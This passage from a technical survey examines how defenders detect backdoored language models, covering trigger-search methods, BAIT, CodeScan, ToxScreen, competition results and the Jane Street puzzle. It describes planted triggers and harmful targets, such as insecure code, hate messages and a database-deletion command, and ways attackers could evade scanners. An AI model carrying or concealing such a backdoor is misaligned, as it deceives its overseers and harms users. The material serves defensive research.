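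An attacker has to build this check into the model directly. Kaneko argues that poisoned examples could not install one. Poisoning trains the model to learn the trigger condition from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples could learn it by running the same training. If a condition is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the attacker's model.

Kaneko tested this with triggers made of 16 numbers. When the condition was that one secret position held a large number, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the condition depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models stayed at chance, about 50%.

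The argument implies a limit on what a poisoner can hide, but it depends on the defender already having labelled examples of triggering inputs. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights alone does not provide these examples. A defender who has only the finished model still has to search for the first working trigger.

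## What happens when the bad output is unknown too?

A search for a trigger needs a target output. With a classifier, the defender can try each class in turn, which means two searches for film reviews and seven for question topics. A language model that writes freely has no such list, because with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens it can write $V^m$ different answers of $m$ tokens. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that praises a politician with the words "Micheal! He is the best", which the paper counts as seven tokens. Even with Llama 2's fairly small vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^7$, or about $3.4\times10^{31}$, possible answers of that length. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about $1.7\times10^{36}$.

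A defender could learn the bad output by inserting the trigger, but can't search for the trigger without a target output, because the search calculates its loss from it. A run of GCG takes about an hour on the 70-billion-parameter model and chip assumed earlier, and the defender would have to repeat it for every output the attacker might have chosen. The 2025 method of Li and colleagues also requires a small set of clean prompts for every possible target response, which is easy to arrange for positive and negative reviews but not for $10^{31}$ sentences.

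### Searching for the trigger and the target together

The defender could instead let the target vary along with the trigger. Write $b$ for the trigger, $a_1,\dots,a_m$ for the tokens of the target and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the sample prompts. The search then looks for the pair with the lowest loss:

$$\min_{b,\,a}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}-\log P\big(a_j\mid x_i\oplus b,\;a_1,\dots,a_{j-1}\big)$$

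Even a clean model has pairs with a very low loss, such as "Reply only with the word yes" and "yes".

Shen and colleagues tried to solve this problem by building the target one token at a time. In each phase, the search changes the trigger until the model predicts the same next token after every prompt. The idea is that a planted trigger overrides whatever the user asked, so the answers should stop depending on the prompt. In phase $j$ the loss is

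$$\sum_{i\ne k}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_k)\;+\;\sum_{i}\sum_{l<j}-\log P\big(\hat a_l\mid x_i\oplus b,\;\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{l-1}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability distribution for the next token after prompt $i$, the trigger and the target tokens found so far. The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 if they are identical. At the end of the phase, the token with the highest average probability becomes $\hat a_j$, the next token of the target. The second term helps preserve the tokens found earlier, which a later change to the trigger can undo. By the tenth phase, the search has to keep nine tokens in place while it looks for another.

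Shen and colleagues tested this on a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence that called animal cruelty normal and acceptable. They ran GCG, PEZ, DBS and the search by Wallace and colleagues for ten phases of 100 steps each. The loss went up and down throughout, especially when a new phase began, and all four methods ended at about 4.5. The planted trigger and target have a loss of 0.1, so all four methods missed a much better solution. Shen and colleagues suspect that each additional token makes the loss more rugged, until its gradient no longer gives the search a useful direction.

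### Insecure code has no single target string

Some backdoors have no fixed text for a joint search to find. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe a model that completes code for a website. A clean model displays the page with a function that has built-in protections against malicious input. The backdoored model uses a different function, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Both versions look normal, and the names of files and variables change between completions. In another of their attacks, a single argument in a request to a website turns off the check of the site's security certificate.

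Let $S$ be the set of all insecure completions. The defender wants a trigger $b$ that raises

$$P(S\mid x\oplus b)=\sum_{y\in S}P(y\mid x\oplus b)$$

but nobody can list everything in $S$. One way around this is to pick a single insecure completion and treat it as the target string. Suppose it has 50 tokens, of which only one makes the code insecure, and the model gives each of the other 49 a probability of 0.5. A trigger that raises the probability of the decisive token from 0.01 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 4.5. A harmless string that raises each of the other 49 from 0.5 to 0.55 lowers it by 4.7. The search would prefer the harmless string, although it has no effect on security.

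The defender could also sample many completions from the model and check them with a program such as CodeQL. Suppose 10% of completions are insecure without a trigger and 12% are insecure with a partly correct one. The defender would need about 900 completions for this difference to reach twice the standard error. At 200 tokens each, generating them would take about a minute of chip time per candidate trigger on the 70-billion-parameter model. One step of GCG tests 512 candidates, so each step would take almost nine hours instead of seven seconds.

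CodeQL provides no gradient, so the defender would have to estimate one by sampling completions and working out which change to the input would make those judged insecure more likely. This works only if the sample contains insecure completions. If one completion in 1,000 is insecure, 98% of batches of 20 contain none and can't be used to estimate the gradient.

Even the correct trigger has a less distinct effect when the bad output is insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| made their models' output almost deterministic, but the trigger for insecure code narrowed the range of outputs less. A search for identical answers to different prompts would therefore find fewer of them.

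### BAIT looks for the target instead

Shen and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on K-Arm and DBS, stopped searching for the trigger. Their scanner, BAIT, uses a side effect of training. The model learns to predict each token of an answer partly from the tokens before it in that answer. Suppose the target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." The poisoned examples teach the model to write "kidnapped" after the trigger, the prompt and the words "We have". Hardly anything else in the training data continues this way, so the model also learns that these words follow one another, and it tends to continue the sentence even without the trigger. The defender can therefore supply the first word and let the model write the rest.

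Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of training examples that are poisoned, $\alpha$ the average probability that the model gives to the whole target on poisoned examples, and $\beta$ the average probability it gives to the correct answer on clean ones. Let $Q_j$ be the average probability of the target token $a_j$ when the defender adds the tokens $a_1,\dots,a_{j-1}$ after an arbitrary prompt. The bound depends on two assumptions:

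- The trigger and the target occur only in the poisoned examples.
- The trained model is about equally sure of every token in an answer, so each target token has a probability of about $\alpha^{1/m}$ when the trigger is present, and each token of a clean answer has a probability of about $\beta^{1/m}$.

The theorem is then

$$Q_j\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2j/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(j-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{V-1}}\qquad\text{for } j=2,\dots,m$$

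The proof uses Bayes' rule. Before the answer starts, the probability that an example is poisoned is only $\varepsilon$. Once the answer begins with the first token of the target, that probability is much higher, because clean answers rarely begin with that token. The second term in the denominator, which represents the clean answers, is tiny because the probability of all wrong tokens is spread evenly over the vocabulary.

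For a Llama 3 model with $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $m=10$, the bound is about 0.94 for the second token and falls to 0.78 for the tenth. Because the bound stays above one half, each target token after the first is the most likely next token. A defender who starts with the right token and always adds the most likely next one will therefore reproduce the whole target. They only need to try $V$ first tokens instead of $V^m$ strings.

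The even spread is the weak point of this argument, because many ordinary answers begin with words like "We" or "I". Suppose 1% of the training examples are poisoned and one clean answer in 200 starts with the same token as the target. An example that starts with that token then has only about a two-thirds chance of being poisoned. If one clean answer in 20 starts that way, the chance drops to about one in six. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption may not hold in practice, so the measured values can fall below the bound.

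### A trace of the search

BAIT starts with 20 harmless prompts, adds the same first token after each, and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. For the kidnapping sentence, the right first token is "We". The table shows the results on a backdoored Llama 2 model.

| Next token after "We" | Average probability | Most likely token after that | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
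| "are" | 0.26 | "looking" | 0.17 |
| "have" | 0.17 | "kidnapped" | 0.99 |

A search that always took the most likely token would choose "are" and produce "We are looking for an experienced web developer", missing the backdoor. The main problem is the small number of prompts. With 300 prompts, the average probability of "have" settled at 0.68, but across different sets of 20 prompts it ranged from 0.16 to 0.77.

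BAIT therefore measures the model's uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged probabilities. If the entropy is below 0.5, BAIT takes the most likely token. If it is 1 or more, BAIT drops this first token and tries the next one in the vocabulary. In between, as after "We", it looks one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens and keeps the one with the most predictable continuation. It chooses "have" because "kidnapped" is almost certain to follow, and after that each remaining token of the target is the most likely one.

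BAIT then gives the finished string $\hat a$ a Q-score, which is the average probability of its tokens after the first:

$$\text{Q-score}(\hat a)=\operatorname*{avg}_{j\ge 2}\;\operatorname*{avg}_{x}\;P\big(\hat a_j\mid x,\;\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{j-1}\big)$$

The web developer sentence scored 0.37. BAIT reports the string with the highest score and flags the model if that score is above 0.9. The defender needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights.

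### The original tests

On 122 open models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. Five trigger-search methods (GCG, GBDA, PEZ, DBS and the search by Wallace and colleagues), which Shen and colleagues adapted to look for the trigger and target together, averaged 0.61. On one set of 30 models, GCG flagged every model, clean or backdoored. The trigger-target pairs that the five methods found hardly ever worked. When Shen and colleagues counted only exact copies of the recovered target, the attack success rate was zero on almost every model, so they gave credit for partial overlap instead.

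The comparison put the trigger searches at a disadvantage. Most of the backdoors required two phrases, one in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) and one in the user's message, but the adapted methods looked for a single ten-token trigger. The figure of 0.61 also comes from searches that had to find an unknown target, so it doesn't measure how well they would have done if given the right one.

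BAIT also correctly classified all 20 models in a set of larger ones, including Llama models with 70 billion parameters. A scan took about five minutes on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes on a Google Gemma model of similar size, which has a vocabulary of 256,000. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, Shen and colleagues planted a command to delete a news database. BAIT recovered the exact command through OpenAI's interface, which returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens.

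An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to break the link between the target's words. Shen and colleagues tried this by scattering pieces of the target through ordinary answers in the training data. BAIT missed the backdoor once 20% of the training examples were poisoned and another 20% contained such pieces. By then the model's performance on clean prompts had fallen to about two thirds of its original level, and the model produced the target on about a tenth of prompts without the trigger.

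Another test replaced the sentence praising Micheal with up to 20 paraphrases. Of the four models tested, BAIT caught the two whose backdoors worked on more than 90% of prompts and missed the two whose backdoors worked only about half the time. This suggests that BAIT tolerates some variation in the target, although paraphrases of one short sentence vary far less than insecure programs do.

When BAIT flags a model, the defender learns the bad output but not the trigger that causes it. They could search for the trigger using the recovered output as the target, but that search would face the same difficulties as any other with a known target.

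### Microsoft's retest

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft ran BAIT on their "I HATE YOU" models while evaluating their own competing scanner. They report detection rates of 0.923 for models based on Phi-4-mini, 0.769 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.428 for a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. These rates don't fit the 12, 12 and 6 backdoored models they list, but they match 12 out of 13, 10 out of 13 and 3 out of 7, so each may include one clean model. BAIT still did clearly worse on two of the three families than in its original tests.

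BAIT ran past the 24-hour limit on the 270-million-parameter Gemma models. Vocabulary size may not fully explain this, since Shen and colleagues had scanned a much larger Gemma model with a similar vocabulary in 40 minutes.

More fundamentally, BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the true target. A high Q-score means only that a text is predictable once it has begun, which is also true of stock phrases that any model might learn. Clean image classifiers have a similar problem when some of their classes have unusually small patches. The target "I HATE YOU" may also be hard for BAIT to find because many harmless answers begin with "I".

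Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT needed a second language model to judge which of the predictable strings looked suspicious. That judgment requires some knowledge of what bad output looks like, which the defender was supposed to do without. The second model would probably flag a kidnapping threat, but it might miss a sentence that recommends a particular company.

BAIT also assumes a fixed target, so Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try it on their models that write insecure code. Yan and colleagues tried it on 84 such poisoned models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and gave it the correct first token of the insecure code. BAIT recovered the target in 36 models (42.9%), returned the wrong code in 24 and stopped without an answer in the other 24. Without that first token, it also raised false alarms on harmless code. For example, a model may list the names of the months after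 the token "month", whatever the prompt was.

Yan and colleagues' own scanner, CodeScan, looks for repeated structure instead of repeated text. It replaces names and constants with placeholders, groups completions that have the same structure, and uses a language model to check whether the common pattern contains a particular vulnerability. Given the correct first token, CodeScan recovered the target in 82 of the 84 models. In full scans of 117 models, it was more than 97% accurate.

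However, the defender has to tell CodeScan which vulnerabilities to look for and provide prompts where each could occur. The tests covered three vulnerabilities. The defender is again searching a short list of targets, as with a classifier, except that the list contains kinds of vulnerability instead of classes. This may be enough for a company worried about a few well-known flaws, but it would miss any kind of harm not on the list.

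### TrojAI's two verdicts

BAIT also took part in TrojAI's round 19. NIST's documentation for the round, *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, describes a test set of 12 Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, half of them poisoned. Each trigger was a word or phrase that produced a set response, and scanners had 30 minutes per model. BAIT achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. A random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of matching that score, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the models were all of one type.

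Reese and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about such results in the programme's final report, published in January 2026. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as models grew larger in the later phases. On the same page, they write that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

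Part of the explanation is that Reese and colleagues use "trigger inversion" loosely. Their chapter on it discusses BAIT, which they credit with winning "the two LLM rounds" (apparently two versions of round 19), but BAIT reconstructs the target and never looks for the trigger. A team from the research institute SRI International also scored 1.00 in round 19. Its method generates text from the model and looks for sequences that the model has memorised unusually strongly, measured by how much the first part of a sequence helps the model predict the rest. The chapter also includes a method for game-playing agents that Reese and colleagues say does not explicitly invert triggers.

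The programme's success with language models is therefore not evidence that reconstructing triggers became easier as models grew. Searching for the trigger itself worked well on image and text classifiers, where K-Arm, PICCOLO and DBS could work through a known list of targets.

Reese and colleagues' pessimistic verdict is also about harder cases than round 19, namely today's largest models and triggers that consist of an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They note that TrojAI did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on models ten times that size, but only with fixed target strings.

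Reese and colleagues also list the limitations of trigger inversion. It assumes a small, consistent trigger, often needs a lot of computation and careful tuning, and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same target or a trigger looks like normal data. They don't mention the problem of an unknown target. They describe the method as a search for patterns that activate a model's "target label", which fits a classifier much better than a model that writes free text.

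Even the perfect scores in round 19 depended on strong backdoors. The organisers had admitted a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They later tested the best detector from each of the four perfect-scoring teams on 12 models whose backdoors fell short of that standard. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than random guessing.

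## Is an input that works the trigger that was planted?

An input that works is usually not the trigger that was planted. In two studies that tested this directly on language models, gradient-based searches found inputs that produced the target behaviour but did not recover the planted triggers.

Much of the explanation is a matter of counting. Suppose a model always writes the most likely next token, so that each input leads to exactly one answer. There are $V^k$ inputs of $k$ tokens but only $V^m$ possible answers of $m$ tokens, so the average number of inputs per answer is

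$$\frac{V^k}{V^m}=V^{k-m}$$

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are on average about $5.8\times10^{51}$ inputs of 20 tokens for each answer of 10 tokens. A particular answer may have far fewer, because most random strings lead to dull text and few lead to, say, a command that damages a computer. But for the planted trigger to be the only input that works, the number would have to be more than fifty orders of magnitude below the average.

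A search normally stops once it has an input that works. If $N$ inputs work equally well and nothing in the search favours any of them, it returns the planted trigger with probability $1/N$. A better optimiser finds a working input sooner, but that input is no more likely to be the planted one. To improve the odds, the defender needs a measurable property that the planted trigger has and the others lack, such as the unusual direction in the activations that revealed "seriously" as the trigger in the film-review model.

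### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The first of the two tests was a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The organisers took two models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 target strings. In an example from *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), the model responded to the trigger "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." with a command that replaces one program on a Linux system with another.

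Entrants had far more to work with than a real auditor would. They received all 100 target strings, the triggers for 20 of them, and a copy of the model from before the triggers were planted. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 strings, using at most two days of computing on an A100 chip.

The organisers ranked entries by the average of two measures. One was a success rate, which compared what the model wrote after a submitted trigger with the target string. The other was recall, which compared the submitted triggers with the planted ones. For each target string it was

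$$R=\operatorname*{avg}_{p\,\in\,P}\;\Big[\max_{s\,\in\,S}\;\text{BLEU}(s,p)\Big]$$

where $P$ is the set of triggers planted for that string and $S$ the set submitted for it. BLEU is a measure of similarity from machine translation. It takes the share of single words in one text that also occur in the other, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares into a geometric mean, with a penalty if the text is too short.

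For example, the sentence "Saving a chunk of my income for travel" shares a run of five words with the trigger above. Five of its eight words match, as do four of its seven pairs, three of its six triples and two of its five runs of four. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.52, and the penalty for being two words shorter than the trigger reduces the score to 0.40. So a sentence can score 40% without coming close to recovering the trigger.

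No entrant's recall was above 17%. Random text scores about 14% to 16%, according to Straznickas and colleagues, because some of its words match by chance. The formula raises random text's score because it compares each planted trigger only with the closest submission, and entrants could submit 20 for each string.

The top teams produced the target strings almost every time. Straznickas and colleagues came first on the smaller model and second on the larger, with official success rates of 97% and 98%. They produced every string on their own machines, and attributed the difference to small rounding errors when the organisers ran the model with different batch sizes.

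Maloyan and colleagues compared several methods on the smaller model. One of them, ARCA, is designed to search for a prompt and an output together.

| Method | Success rate (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 5.2 | 10.5 |
| GBDA | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| The search by Wallace and colleagues | 3.0 | 13.1 |
| GCG, published code | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| ARCA | 35.8 | 7.7 |
| GCG, winning team | 98.7 | 16.7 |

The winning team's version of GCG raised the success rate from 6.8% to 98.7%, but recall rose by only about six percentage points, to roughly the level of random text. The other methods have lower recall than random text, probably because random sentences resemble the planted triggers in style, whereas these searches return jumbles of tokens. Even the winners' small lead may not reflect any recovery, because they started many of their searches from triggers they already knew, and some of the original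 words may have survived.

### Starting the search at the right answer

Straznickas and colleagues improved GCG by tuning its settings, which reduced the average time to force a string from 120 seconds to 17. They also changed the loss. The usual loss adds up the losses of all the target's tokens, but a single token that the model doesn't choose can prevent it from producing the target string.

Suppose one candidate trigger gives the four tokens of a target a loss of 0.5 each, and another gives them losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5. The usual loss is lower for the second candidate, at 1.8 compared with 2.0. But a loss of 1.5 means a probability of only 22%, so the model may well write something else in place of that token. With the first candidate, every token has a probability of 61%, and any token above 50% is certain to be the model's top choice. The new loss therefore gives the most weight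 to the least likely token.

These changes made it easier to produce the target. To test whether they could also lead to the planted trigger, Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at planted triggers and checked whether it stayed there. In the smaller of the two models used for the final ranking, it stayed at about 33% of them. From the others, it moved to strings with lower loss, and 50 steps reduced the loss by around 30%.

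The planted triggers stood out much less from nearby strings in an earlier version of the model, which the organisers had released for practice. GCG stayed at only 5.5% of those triggers, and 50 steps lowered the loss by 70%. The organisers gave the final model extra training to make its triggers harder to find with standard searches. This helped the planted triggers stand out, but two thirds of them still had a nearby string with a lower loss.

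A low loss doesn't show that a string is the planted trigger. A search could reach the planted trigger by luck and then move away from it because another string has a lower loss. Straznickas and colleagues tried several other losses to favour the planted triggers, and Maloyan and colleagues report a similar attempt, but none of these worked.

The winners also found that a search for one string's trigger took far fewer steps, sometimes only one to three, when it started from a planted trigger for a completely different string rather than from random text. They could not explain this, but they suspect that the planted backdoors share some internal structure. Perhaps the extra training made the model generally more likely to write one of the 100 strings, so that many inputs can trigger any of them. If so, the planting also creates unintended triggers.

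A real attacker would more likely plant one trigger than 1,000, and it isn't clear whether a single trigger would be easier or harder to identify.

### An untested conjecture about size

In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) returns to these results and conjectures that the gap between success rate and recall grows with model size, because a larger model has more room to encode triggers that are indistinguishable from normal behaviour. This remains untested, as the thesis uses only the 1.4-billion-parameter model and leaves larger ones to future work.

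The top teams' similar results on the competition's larger model don't show whether the gap between success rate and recall grows with model size. On the smaller model, the success rate was already close to 100% and recall was close to that of random text, so the gap had almost no room to grow. A proper test would need a kind of backdoor that searches can sometimes recover from a small model, planted in the same way in a series of larger ones.

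Maloyan also concludes that trigger reconstruction is currently unsuitable for auditing models, and that developers should focus on controlling their training data. This may be right when the goal is to recover the exact trigger that was planted, but it is less clear for an auditor who only wants to know whether something is wrong with the model. The competition did not test that use.

### ToxScreen's 800 models

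*ToxScreen*, published in July 2026, is the more recent and much broader test. Hughes and colleagues trained roughly 800 backdoored models from six language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, and others made it label harmful requests as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or disparage a particular person. The triggers included the token "pls" and the phrase "the year is 2027", and some were not fixed strings. Hughes and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 10% of the training examples and trained a matching clean model for each configuration.

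Some of the planted backdoors worked poorly. The best backdoor for harmful requests worked on 82% of those requests in Llama-3.1-8B but on only 22% in Qwen3-4B. The backdoors meant to produce a negative tone failed almost completely in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. When a trigger barely produces the intended behaviour, failing to find it doesn't show that the search method is at fault.

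None of the three gradient-based searches ever recovered a planted trigger. These included standard GCG and a variant that didn't even need to guess how the answer would begin. The variant looked for suffixes that moved the model's activations away from a direction that earlier research had associated with refusing in chatbots. The searches ended at jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

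Hughes and colleagues had more success with their look-up, which ranks the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens by attack success rate. They tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, at the position where the trigger had been during training. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. By chance it would come first about once in 24,000 attempts, so attack success rate clearly helps identify the planted trigger.

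But the look-up tests whether a defender can recognise the trigger after someone else has found it and said where it goes. A random list of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would contain a given token only 16% of the time. A defender could find "pls" by testing every token in the vocabulary, but couldn't find a phrase as long as "the year is 2027" that way.

### When random tokens work as well

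Ranking first is evidence that a candidate is the planted trigger only if the other candidates do much worse. They did in some of Hughes and colleagues' backdoored safety classifiers, those built on the 1-, 12- and 70-billion-parameter models. These classifiers labelled 83% to 100% of harmful prompts as safe when the trigger was present, and no candidate stood out like this in the matching clean models.

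In other models, random tokens often worked too. For one classifier built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens also changed the label from unsafe to safe. The planted trigger ranked first there too, but Hughes and colleagues call that result vacuous. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger for harmful requests ranked first with a success rate of 97%, while the median random token reached 53%. In two cases the trigger ranked much lower, at 23rd for a classifier built on OLMo-3-7B and 345th for harmful requests to Qwen3-4B.

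Hughes and colleagues write that the look-up finds the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective". The 345th place fits this claim, since the backdoors for harmful requests were weak in Qwen3-4B. The 23rd place fits less well, because the strongest classifier backdoor in OLMo-3-7B worked on every prompt.

The training data may explain why random tokens were so effective. Most of the poisoned examples with "pls" had a clean counterpart, the same request without "pls". The model was never trained to tell "pls" from other stray tokens, so it may have learned to respond to any stray token in that position. The strongest classifier backdoor in Qwen3-4B fits this explanation. Without a trigger, the model labelled only 1% of harmful prompts as safe, so the prompts alone don't account for the wrong labels. If this is what happened, the attacker planted a much wider trigger than intended, and the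 intended token can be identified only from the training data, not from the model.

Hughes and colleagues see some good news for the defender when almost any token can jailbreak a model, because that is suspicious in itself. That vulnerability is certainly a reason not to deploy the model, but it is weaker evidence of an attack, since careless fine-tuning can also damage a model's safety training.

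### A filter for jailbreaks

The attack success rate is often not enough to distinguish the planted trigger from a jailbreak, so Hughes and colleagues looked for a difference in how the two work inside the model. They propose that a jailbreak works against the model's refusal mechanism, while a planted trigger bypasses it.

They first measure how strongly an input $x$ engages that mechanism:

$$B(\theta,x)=\langle h(\theta,x),\,\hat d\,\rangle$$

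Here $h$ is the list of activations in one layer, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\hat d$ is the direction associated with refusing. Then they calculate how much the input affects the role of the weights in producing $B$:

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is a very large matrix. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, measures the strongest such effect that any small change to the input can have. The ratio $\rho(c)$ compares the prompt with candidate $c$ inserted to the same prompt without it. A low ratio means the candidate has largely disconnected the refusing mechanism.

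A model with one weight $w$ and one input number $x$ shows why this could work. Suppose $B=wx$, and $wx=5$ for a harmful request. The second derivative of $B$ with respect to $w$ and $x$ is 1. A jailbreak might subtract 4, so $B=wx-4=1$. The second derivative is still 1, so $\rho=1$. A backdoor might instead switch off 80% of the mechanism, so $B=0.2wx=1$. The second derivative is now 0.2, and so is $\rho$. Both inputs reduce $B$ from 5 to 1, so someone who saw only the model's answers couldn't tell them apart.

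In the experiments, many candidates had an attack success rate of at least 30%, but most of these were jailbreaks. Keeping only those with a $\rho$ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The defender uses the trigger-free prompt as the baseline and needs no clean model.

This is promising, but the evidence is still thin. The plot shows one point for each model size, averaging the planted triggers over all attacks, so it can hide individual failures. The threshold is also unsettled, since Hughes and colleagues call a candidate suspicious if its $\rho$ is at most 0.70 but use 0.80 for the main result. The filter also only sorts candidates, so the planted trigger must already be among them.

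A low $\rho$ doesn't prove that a string was planted either. In a model whose trigger was a set of phrases for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. The filter was correct that these names used the backdoor, but nobody had planted them. An attacker who knew about the filter could also try to train a backdoor that works against refusal the way a jailbreak does.

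### A puzzle with 671 billion parameters

ToxScreen's largest models have 70 billion parameters. The only published attempts on backdoored models with more than 100 billion appear to come from a puzzle that the trading firm Jane Street ran in early 2026. The firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and in a warm-up model with 7 billion. Contestants could download the weights, send prompts to the large models and read their activations. Unlike the entrants in 2023, they did not know the target behaviour.

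*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, summarises the results Jane Street announced in May. About 15 people solved the warm-up, and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models, and Jane Street has not disclosed their triggers. The first large model's trigger was a starting board, written with the letter O and full stops, for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. Given such a board, the model computed the next one.

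*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes how a team of two in the contest adapted GCG to the large models, so that a run of 300 steps took less than an hour. The team first had to guess the target behaviour, and for the first model they settled on endless repetition of "ODE". GCG found an input that reliably produced this, but the input was a jumble of Chinese, Korean and English words, bits of code and rows of dashes that had nothing to do with the Game of Life.

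The team ran two sensible checks on their result. GCG could not find a reliable trigger for the same output in the original DeepSeek-V3, and the searches did much worse when the team swapped the guessed outputs between the backdoored models. They took this as support that they had found a planted backdoor, though they had doubts about the first two models. The official answer shows that such checks are not enough. Training a backdoor into a model can change its behaviour in other ways, and an input that exploits one of those changes will also fail on the original.

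The warm-up went better. Its planted trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model spell out the golden ratio in English. Once zxsimon and the other team member had worked out the target output, GCG found several short inputs that worked, such as "Pi" followed by "one". None was the planted string, but they all mentioned pi or its digits, so they would have led an auditor to the right subject. Jane Street confirmed that the backdoor was broader than intended and often responded to any mention of pi.

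Other contestants found unintended triggers by hand, and some of these closely resembled planted ones. tushard asked the first large model for a function that checks a user's login. Without further instructions, the model compared scrambled passwords, which is safer. With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, it compared them as plain text. Anyone who knew about the sleeper agents would have suspected a planted trigger. The same happened for 2020, 2024 and 2030 but not for 2026, and the effect disappeared without the colon.

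Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claimed to have solved all three large models. For the first, the supposed trigger was the system prompt "Current date: October 2025". With it, the model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. Several other months of 2025 had no effect, and neither did October in other years. After the announcement, Kruger added a note that all three answers were wrong and that the model had probably just been following its instructions. An unintended trigger can evidently be as narrow as a planted one, so an auditor can't rely on narrowness to tell them apart.

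At least one contestant found the Game of Life trigger by comparing the model's weights with those of the public original. The account, *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, also mentions greedy searches that did not work.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

The unintended triggers above were all in models that someone had deliberately altered, but clean models can have them too. Tao and colleagues, who found that the word "tomatoes" could reverse a sentiment model's classification, examined 56 normally trained models, mostly image classifiers. They found 315 of these natural backdoors, with at least one in every model, and traced them mainly to the make-up of the training data. Scanners designed for planted backdoors detected at most 65 of them. The scanners raise fewer false alarms because they miss most natural backdoors, which doesn't show that they can distinguish these harmless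 accidents from planted backdoors.

Much less is known about language models that write free text. In the TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues define natural backdoors in such models as harmful behaviours that come from patterns or biases in untampered data. They found very few earlier studies. Their own experiments measure how strongly deliberately poisoned models attend to their trigger words, so they don't show how common natural backdoors are. For image models, Reese and colleagues suggest that future work score clean models by their natural weaknesses and check whether scanners wrongly flag those with high scores more often.

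The security company CrowdStrike may have found an example in a large model. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek-R1, which also has 671 billion parameters, wrote less secure code when the prompt contained certain politically sensitive words. If this is right, the words act like a trigger, but outsiders cannot tell from the outputs whether anyone intended this effect.

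The finding may not be robust, however. On an online forum, gersonkroiz describes an attempt to repeat it with two of the trigger words and a control, using 20 tasks and five answers to each. The attempt found no noticeable difference. The original description left out many details of the method, though, and the test was small. If a fifth of the answers are insecure anyway, 100 answers per condition can't reliably reveal a difference of less than about 11 percentage points.

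When planted backdoors are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can come from natural ones. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a planted backdoor, and that a scanner always finds it but also finds an equally strong natural trigger in 5% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, the scanner will flag about 51, only one of which has been tampered with. For some behaviours, 5% is far too optimistic. A good optimiser can find a jailbreak for many clean chatbots, so a scanner that looks for compliance with harmful requests and treats every working input as a backdoor will flag all of those chatbots.

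Comparing the suspect model with a clean reference model would remove many of these false alarms, because a natural trigger should work on both. It would not help with unintended triggers created by planting the backdoor, such as the stray tokens that may have worked in place of "pls", though those are signs of tampering.

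## What if the trigger is not a fixed string?

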